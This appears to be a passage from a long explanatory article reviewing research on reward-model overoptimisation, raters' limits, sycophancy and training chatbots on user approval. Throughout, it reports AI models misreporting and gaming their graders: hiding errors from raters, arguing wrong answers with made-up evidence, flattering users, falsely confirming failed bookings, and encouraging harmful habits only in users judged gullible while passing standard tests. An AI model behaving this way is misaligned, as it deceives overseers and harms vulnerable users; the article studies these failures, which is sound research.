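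The possible gain therefore grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The formula also suggests that K should grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples. The formula does not give the starting value of K, because that depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

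To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the proposed formula. The evidence is therefore strong for steeply diminishing returns but weaker for the square root. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy. Their experiments select or reweight answers already written by a fixed model.

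The theory explains why quality stops improving, but not why it then falls. It assumes that the proxy makes the best possible estimate from the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder would eventually stop helping, but would do no harm. Quality falls in Gao and colleagues' curves because real reward models can overrate answers unlike those in their training data.

### Removing the reward model does not remove the problem

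Since 2023, many developers have skipped the separate reward model. The best known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the answer's reward and β is now the weight on the KL penalty. An answer's reward can therefore be inferred from how much training has raised its probability. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

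*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC on summarising Reddit posts. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven settings of β, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against ones written by people. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew, and the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted them well. With a loose KL constraint, models often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data.

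The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline, so a preference for longer summaries does not fully explain it.

Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of how DPO can fail to rule out an unrated reply. Suppose one rater prefers reply A to reply B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated a third reply. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, DPO's training loss is the same for every policy that keeps them equally likely, whether it splits its replies evenly between A and B or almost always sends the third reply. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible replies.

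### KL penalties and early stopping

When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. A heavier penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping training earlier would have. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

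In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained small proxy reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With a single reward model, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent overoptimisation, but it also removed a substantial part of the gain.

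Early stopping requires fewer resources, and in the worked example it tolerates fairly large errors in choosing when to stop. Stopping at either 6 or 22,000 samples loses a quarter of the peak gain. However, the peak is hard to locate because the proxy score keeps rising past it. Rafailov and colleagues found that for a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward predicted the win rate well.

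A developer therefore needs a second judge. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) checked their trained models with two judges, a large reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies and a general language model not trained on them. The language model revealed more reward hacking. A judge trained on the same data as the proxy can share its mistakes, so a developer who relied on it might stop optimising too late.

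### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

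score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose four of the models give draft A a score of 2 and the fifth gives it −3, while all five give draft B 0.5. The mean for A is 1, so averaging selects A. The lowest score for A is −3, and with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is −1, so both cautious rules select B.

In best-of-n sampling, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with single reward models when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were flipped. Both figures are for 12,500 samples, by which point the single models had already overoptimised, so the advantage would be smaller if sampling from the single models had stopped before overoptimisation began. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the decline in gold scores but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a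 single model needed, prevented the decline with no notable loss in performance.

Ensembles did less well when Eisenstein and colleagues trained them on real human comparisons. They tried ensembles whose members shared a pretrained language model and differed only in their later training, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately from scratch. In best-of-n summarisation, with a larger reward model as the judge, summaries selected using a single reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining.

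But some faults remained even with the more varied ensemble. Only about 8% of the answers in the assistant training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Five reward models trained on the support desk's ratings would probably all score draft A higher.

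The computing resources an ensemble needs are a smaller obstacle. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three scoring layers, which reached about the same gold score as three separate models. But the three layers share the rest of the model, so they seem unlikely to solve the problem of shared errors.

### Fresh labels

Developers can instead keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model each time. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Split a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the rounds add up to

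d(α − β log d + β log k)

Collecting fresh labels over k rounds adds βd log k to the gain from a single run. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 7.4 ends with no improvement, whereas four rounds covering the same distance would gain about 5.1. This estimate is almost certainly too optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that distances add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models, using labels from a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only those from the latest round.

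The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was most reliable, although it discards earlier progress. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it often kept bad behaviour it had learned early on. Their gold model labelled every round by the same standard, so they did not test what happens when raters' standards shift.

### Optimising for an uncertain reward

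Developers can also plan for the reward model being wrong. Standard robust optimisation picks the policy with the best result under the worst plausible reward. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that this is too cautious. They instead minimise the worst plausible regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen policy's result and the best policy's result under the same reward.

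Suppose draft A scores 1.2 and draft B scores 0.2, and the two scores could be wrong by 2 points in total. Always sending A risks a regret of 1, because B might really be worth 2.2. Sending A 75% of the time limits the regret to 0.75, whichever score is wrong, and no other mix does better. Standard robust optimisation would give an even split despite the evidence that A is better, and the regret would be 1.5 if A is worth 3.2. When the possible error is small enough, minimising the worst-case regret means always sending A.

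To apply this to a language model, Wang, Liu and Blanchet add a bonus to the reward of sampled answers whose probability may be too low. They increase the bonus as the policy moves away from its starting point. The rest of the training is GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. They compared the methods by each one's highest gold score, measured as a gain over the starting policy.

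| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The regret method beat plain GRPO by about 13%. A simpler version, which gave the whole bonus to a single sampled answer, reached only 1.17, so the implementation matters a lot. Both ensembles did worse than PPO with a single reward model, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found. The ranking of these methods seems to depend heavily on the models and settings.

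The policy in these experiments had only half a billion parameters, and the gold judge was another reward model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also used that judge to set the initial allowance for error and to tune the method. A company without a gold model would need new human ratings for both. It would also need them to decide when to stop, because even the regret method can make a policy worse once the policy has moved too far from its starting point.

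## Can human raters tell when the reward has gone wrong?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Raters compared short clips that showed the scene from one angle. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to be holding the ball, and the raters rewarded it for this. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, includes a clip of this behavior.

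The reward model correctly predicted which clips raters would prefer, so the fault here was in the raters' judgement. A larger reward model, an ensemble or more comparisons from the same camera would have brought training closer to that judgement, and training would still have rewarded the same trick.

### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened. In its model, the rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever looks better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so the reward it learns measures how good the behaviour looks to the rater. More comparisons make that measure more precise but don't correct it.

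In the main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. The assistant first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also make the attempt with error messages switched off, so that a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. Suppose a hidden failure is 1 point worse for the user than a visible one. When the second package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the driver or failed and hid it.

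| After installing the driver | True value (50% chance of success) | How it looks (suspicion 50%) | True value (10% chance of success) | How it looks (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Suspicion is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log is silent. In the first case it is 50%, so the rater values a silent log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. The best choice is to try openly, which is worth 3.5. But hiding errors appears to the rater to be worth 4.5 on average, because half the time the rater sees a success worth 11 in total and half the time a silent log worth −2. RLHF would therefore train the assistant to hide its errors.

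Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to raters than a reference policy (here, the truly best one) and makes them overestimate its results by more on average. The definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything. Draft A fits it too, because a rater who doesn't have the refund policy overestimates the reply that promises an automatic refund.

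In the second case, the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. But the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, and so rates stopping at −4.4. The assistant gets its best rating by making an open attempt that will probably fail, although the true reward for this is 3.5 points lower than for stopping. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the policy makes raters underestimate it less but does worse on the true objective. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss the next steps. A support assistant might paste the whole refund policy into every reply because raters like to see proof, although the customer only needs the form.

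When what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof starts from the fact that how good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A worse policy can therefore look better only if it raises the overestimate or lowers the underestimate.

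Making raters more suspicious helps in the first case, where the assistant logs its errors openly once suspicion passes five sixths. In the second case, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right choice, because an attempt with errors hidden produces either the same silent log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping. A rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hid failures would make no error on average, but that frequency changes during training, so the rater would have to keep updating their estimate.

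Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could correct for what raters believe, using simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The correction led to the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were off, so comparisons reveal only the average value of the two. These are small worked examples without human participants, and they assume that raters judge consistently given what they believe, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

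### When raters have too little time

Sometimes a rater has all the material needed for a correct judgement but can't get through it all. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had such raters judge a model's outputs on two tasks, before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people roughly 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Raters had ten minutes to judge the program and could write and run their own tests.

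Wen and colleagues trained models in three set-ups. For question answering, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second, after dismissing recruits who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything. Raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had written an answer. In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness hardly improved.

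| Training set-up | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters did worse than chance after the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model. Even before that training, they chose wrongly between two answers about 42% of the time, which suggests that three minutes was already too short.

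The approval and error figures can be combined to estimate how much of the rise in approval came from wrong outputs. If correctness stayed the same, the share of all outputs that were both wrong and approved rose by half the sum of the increases in approval and error. For programming, that share rose by about 14 points, so wrong programs account for nearly all of the rise in approval. For the task-specific reward model, it rose by 10.8 points, more than the total rise in approval of 6.0 points, so raters must also have approved fewer of the correct answers.

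Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question-answering set-ups and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters can't explain these results. Raters didn't make less effort, either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to find out what had persuaded them. Both the original and the trained question-answering models produced made-up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its argument could switch from one answer to the other. The trained model argued for the same answer throughout. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

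The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the three to five tests a rater typically tried, while the original model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and it had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The rater rejected the original model's program for the same problem, although it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

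As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and raters approved their wrong outputs far less often than wrong outputs from the models trained on flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Could the model see the passage?

The experiment's design may explain much of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither question-answering reward model was given the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The original paper's appendix lists the same inputs.

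The training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, around a tenth of the average length, so the model saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and in 86–88% of cases it judged that they no longer contained enough to settle the question. When they repeated the training, each of their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. If a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't recognise it, the model can raise its score only by arguing better.

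They then gave the full passage to the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%.

The missing text doesn't explain the whole effect, though. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts had already removed that decline. They had the computing budget to rework only one of the three set-ups, and they didn't repeat the study with human raters.

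According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the flawed reward models were part of the design, since real raters also work with limited information. That reasonably describes many rating jobs, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages. A developer who wanted correct answers would surely let the reward model read those passages.

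The human results still show how people judged those particular outputs, but they no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. The question-answering experiment is better evidence for Lang and colleagues' point, because it shows what training produces when the grader can't see what makes an answer right. The support desk's raters have never seen the refund policy, so they are in much the same position as those reward models.

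The programming result is less exposed to this criticism, but it has other weaknesses. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. The reward is also questionable, because a developer with 34 tests would normally use more than two. Wen and colleagues chose two because raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The resulting reward imitated a hurried rater fairly well. Its correlation with raters' judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between raters and true correctness. With only ten raters, however, the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

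All the original models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A more capable model would find the correct answer more often and so gain less from persuasion, but it would probably also be more persuasive when wrong. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only that the original study measured how strong that incentive is in practice.

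### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters can also have consistent preferences that have little to do with quality. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive or long. In another study they describe, a model trained against a reward model fitted to votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, wrote longer answers of lower quality. Raters have some reason to prefer confident answers, since confidence, like length, often goes with knowledge, but a model can learn to sound certain without knowing more.

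Researchers have studied raters' preference for agreement more than any other bias because it could cause sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) showed how common sycophancy was in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

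To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 described each pair of replies in terms of 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

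Sharma and colleagues found that no single feature of a reply changed the chance that raters preferred it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

They tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a model wrote 4,096 replies agreeing with the mistaken user, and the researchers kept the one a reward model scored as most convincing. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored this reply above a short, plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually beat the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher in 45% of cases.

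Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually picked the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so flattery can't explain their errors, and presumably they couldn't tell which reply was true. But the researchers had asked a model to argue for the falsehood and selected its best attempt, so raters would rarely see such persuasive errors in ordinary work.

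### How a slight preference grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how optimisation can enlarge an effect as small as 6 percentage points. It starts from the same result as DPO, that the best policy weights each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β). Agreement with false beliefs therefore becomes more common exactly when e^(r/β) is higher on average for replies that agree than for replies that correct the user.

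Suppose a user states a false belief, and the assistant can either agree or correct it. Raters choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, so its reward is 0.24 higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the untrained assistant agrees 30% of the time, then with β at 0.2 the trained one agrees 59% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

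This example assumes that nothing else separates the two replies. In Sharma and colleagues' data, raters also rewarded truthfulness, which favours the correction and could outweigh the preference for agreement. Even then, strong optimisation can reverse the result. Suppose an assistant starts out agreeing half the time. Every correction has a reward of 1, while 99 out of 100 agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and the hundredth, which is unusually persuasive, has a reward of 3. With β at 1, training makes agreement less common, as expected from its lower average reward. With β at 0.2, the persuasive reply dominates, and the assistant ends up agreeing more than 99% of the time.

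Shapira and colleagues prove a similar condition for best-of-n sampling. They also show that the change is small when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of reply. For example, if the model almost never endorses a false belief, training has very little to amplify. In their experiments, agreeing with a false belief received a higher reward on a substantial share of prompts, and these reward gaps predicted which way behaviour changed.

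The effect on sycophancy can differ even for a single reward model, depending on how it is used. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes both became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' comparisons can't be its only source.

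### Agreement when the user is wrong

The most important question, then, is how raters treat agreement when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta published the most detailed measurement so far in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026). They used a language model to label whether each user's claim was valid and how much each reply agreed with it. The labels matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. They applied this method to three sets of human comparisons: the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had sampled, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects the choices of people in five countries to study differences in values.

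The table gives, in percentage points, the chance that the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did, minus the chance that it agreed less.

| Type of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

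The overall preference for agreement is modest, and ties are the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference appears where the user is right and agreement is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that preferred replies were slightly more sycophantic in four datasets.

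Agreement could mislead a reward model even when raters are right to prefer it. If users are usually right, the model may learn that agreement itself is good and reward it even when users are wrong. This would be a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, as with length. Asking raters to be more careful would not help, because they would have made no mistake.

AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges told either to emphasise or to suppress those values. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judges emphasised them. The effect is small given that the researchers chose values likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered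 it in others.

The large differences between the datasets suggest that it matters who judges and what they are asked to do. Anthropic's crowdworkers imagined that they had written the requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters were real users comparing replies to their own messages. A user who asks whether they treated a friend badly has a personal interest in the answer that a paid rater lacks. Chatbot Arena's voters showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, at 23.4 points. As the stakes of the claim rose from low to high, their overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the replies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being the user.

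## What happens when users' approval becomes the reward?

Chatbot users rate answers to their own questions, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and developers have good reasons to train on those ratings. Users provide them for free, so a company can keep retraining a model without hiring anyone. Users also know what they meant to ask better than paid raters, who mostly judge answers to other people's questions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval also suits a company commercially, because people who like a product use it more.

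But users have a personal stake in the answer, as the Chatbot Arena votes suggested. They also rate it before they know how things will turn out. If the customer who paid twice gives draft A a thumbs-up, that rating is already in the training data by the time the refund fails to arrive.

When users judge the model, it also has information about the person judging it. A user's messages, and anything the product has stored about them from earlier chats, can show what that person is likely to reward. The model usually has no such information about a paid rater, so training can reinforce only tricks that work on raters in general.

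### Training on simulated clicks

The usual form of RLHF needs comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but a click rates only one answer. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024 for data of this kind. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Like DPO, KTO uses the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities:

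ℓ = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Training increases sigmoid(β(ℓ − z)) for answers with a thumbs-up and sigmoid(β(z − ℓ)) for answers with a thumbs-down. The reference point z is the policy's KL divergence from π_ref, which is the average of ℓ over the policy's own answers. Training therefore pushes ℓ above that average for approved answers and below it for rejected ones.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already received safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the model held conversations of one or two exchanges, and another language model, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated its replies from 1 to 10. In three of the four settings, this simulated user was the original Llama model. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth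 as thumbs-downs, so 160 conversations gave ten of each. One pass of KTO over these selected conversations produced the model for the next round, and training continued until the ratings levelled off.

At first, every simulated user gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
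|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to keep drinking, gambling, stealing or similar | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hide the failure |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

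Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme, even though the model could discover them only by chance and its safety training discouraged them. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

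In the booking setting, users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant reported an error. They couldn't see the failed booking attempt, so they gave good ratings when the assistant said the booking had gone through. Such false claims of success are the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues had described in theory. The model also learned to keep asking for details without mentioning the error, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. The experiment's design may have encouraged this last habit, because the error message ended with an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error, which made it harder for the assistant to offer another attempt.

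The results held for more than one model and more than one algorithm. Three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems. So did Llama when the researchers trained it to imitate its best-rated conversations, although it learned more slowly. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to produce more harm than training on short ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a person talks to the same assistant for months.

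### How training can single out a few users

Users probably wouldn't all reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users, most of whom gave better ratings to honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving properly with everyone else.

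A small example shows why a minority this small can matter. Suppose the two kinds of user rate two kinds of reply as follows.

| | Honest reply | Reply that encourages the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user (2%) | 5 | 9 |
| Other user (98%) | 8 | 2 |

A model that cannot tell users apart gets its highest average rating, 7.94, by always being honest. If it can tell them apart, it can raise the average to 8.02 by encouraging only the gameable 2% and staying honest with everyone else. It loses nothing with the other users, so this earns more reward however few gameable users there are. A developer watching the average would see a rise of 0.08 points.

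The rarer these users are, the better the model has to be at recognising them. With these ratings, encouragement has the higher expected reward when the chance that a user is gameable exceeds 60%. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue in the conversation must be about 74 times as common among them as among other users to raise that chance to 60%, compared with 1.5 times if half are gameable.

Each user in the main experiment came with a profile, which gave the model a very strong clue by describing gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. When Williams and colleagues tried other clues, the model readily learned to target users who liked red rather than blue. Without profiles, and with only faint hints in the user's message, it struggled to tell users apart in a single exchange but managed it in two. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it gave harmful replies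 in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% with the others. But half the users in these tests were gameable, so the results don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from faint clues.

With real clicks, a minority could have more influence than its size suggests, because most users rarely rate anything. If gameable users made up 2% of all users and gave a thumbs-up in every conversation, while only one conversation in 16 overall received one, they would supply 32% of the thumbs-ups.

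### Safeguards that failed

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test for toxic language, and often found no change. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. This is unsurprising because the harmful replies depended on a kind of user who did not appear in the tests.

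The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, harmful replies in the therapy setting fell only slightly. Scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model was safer than it was.

Filtering out harmful conversations with GPT-4o-mini before training worked better. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that turned the rejected conversations into thumbs-downs. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained.

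In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, often missed this subtler evasion, even though it could see the failed booking attempt and had been told that hiding an error was deceptive. A filter becomes part of the grader, so training favours whatever both the user and the filter let through.

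The models' written reasoning was not a reliable warning of harmful replies either. Williams and colleagues let a model trained with 10% gameable users reason privately before it replied. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, even though training had never rewarded the reasoning.

### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the researchers wrote the prompts that determined what those users would reward. They also made the booking tool fail every time, and in the advice setting they gave users who made the harmful choice a good experience, which raised those users' later ratings. A critic could fairly say that the researchers built the result into the set-up.

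Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their setup are unrealistic. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would, and they argue that repeatedly training on real people in these situations would be very costly and perhaps unethical. Their main reply is the 2% result, which means the simulated feedback only has to resemble that of a small minority of users. They also cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with real raters, and argue that users should be easier to mislead than outside raters because the model has more information about users.

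The reply about minorities is partly persuasive, because it is easy to believe that two people in a hundred would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that told them to keep gambling. It is less certain that a model could identify those people among real users, who don't come with a profile describing them as gullible. Wen and colleagues' experiment adds less support than it seemed to in 2024, because its question-answering reward models never saw the passages.

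The simulated users were also the only source of reward. Commercial developers usually combine clicks with other signals, some of which penalise flattery, so the outcome depends on how much weight each signal gets. OpenAI changed the balance between its signals in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

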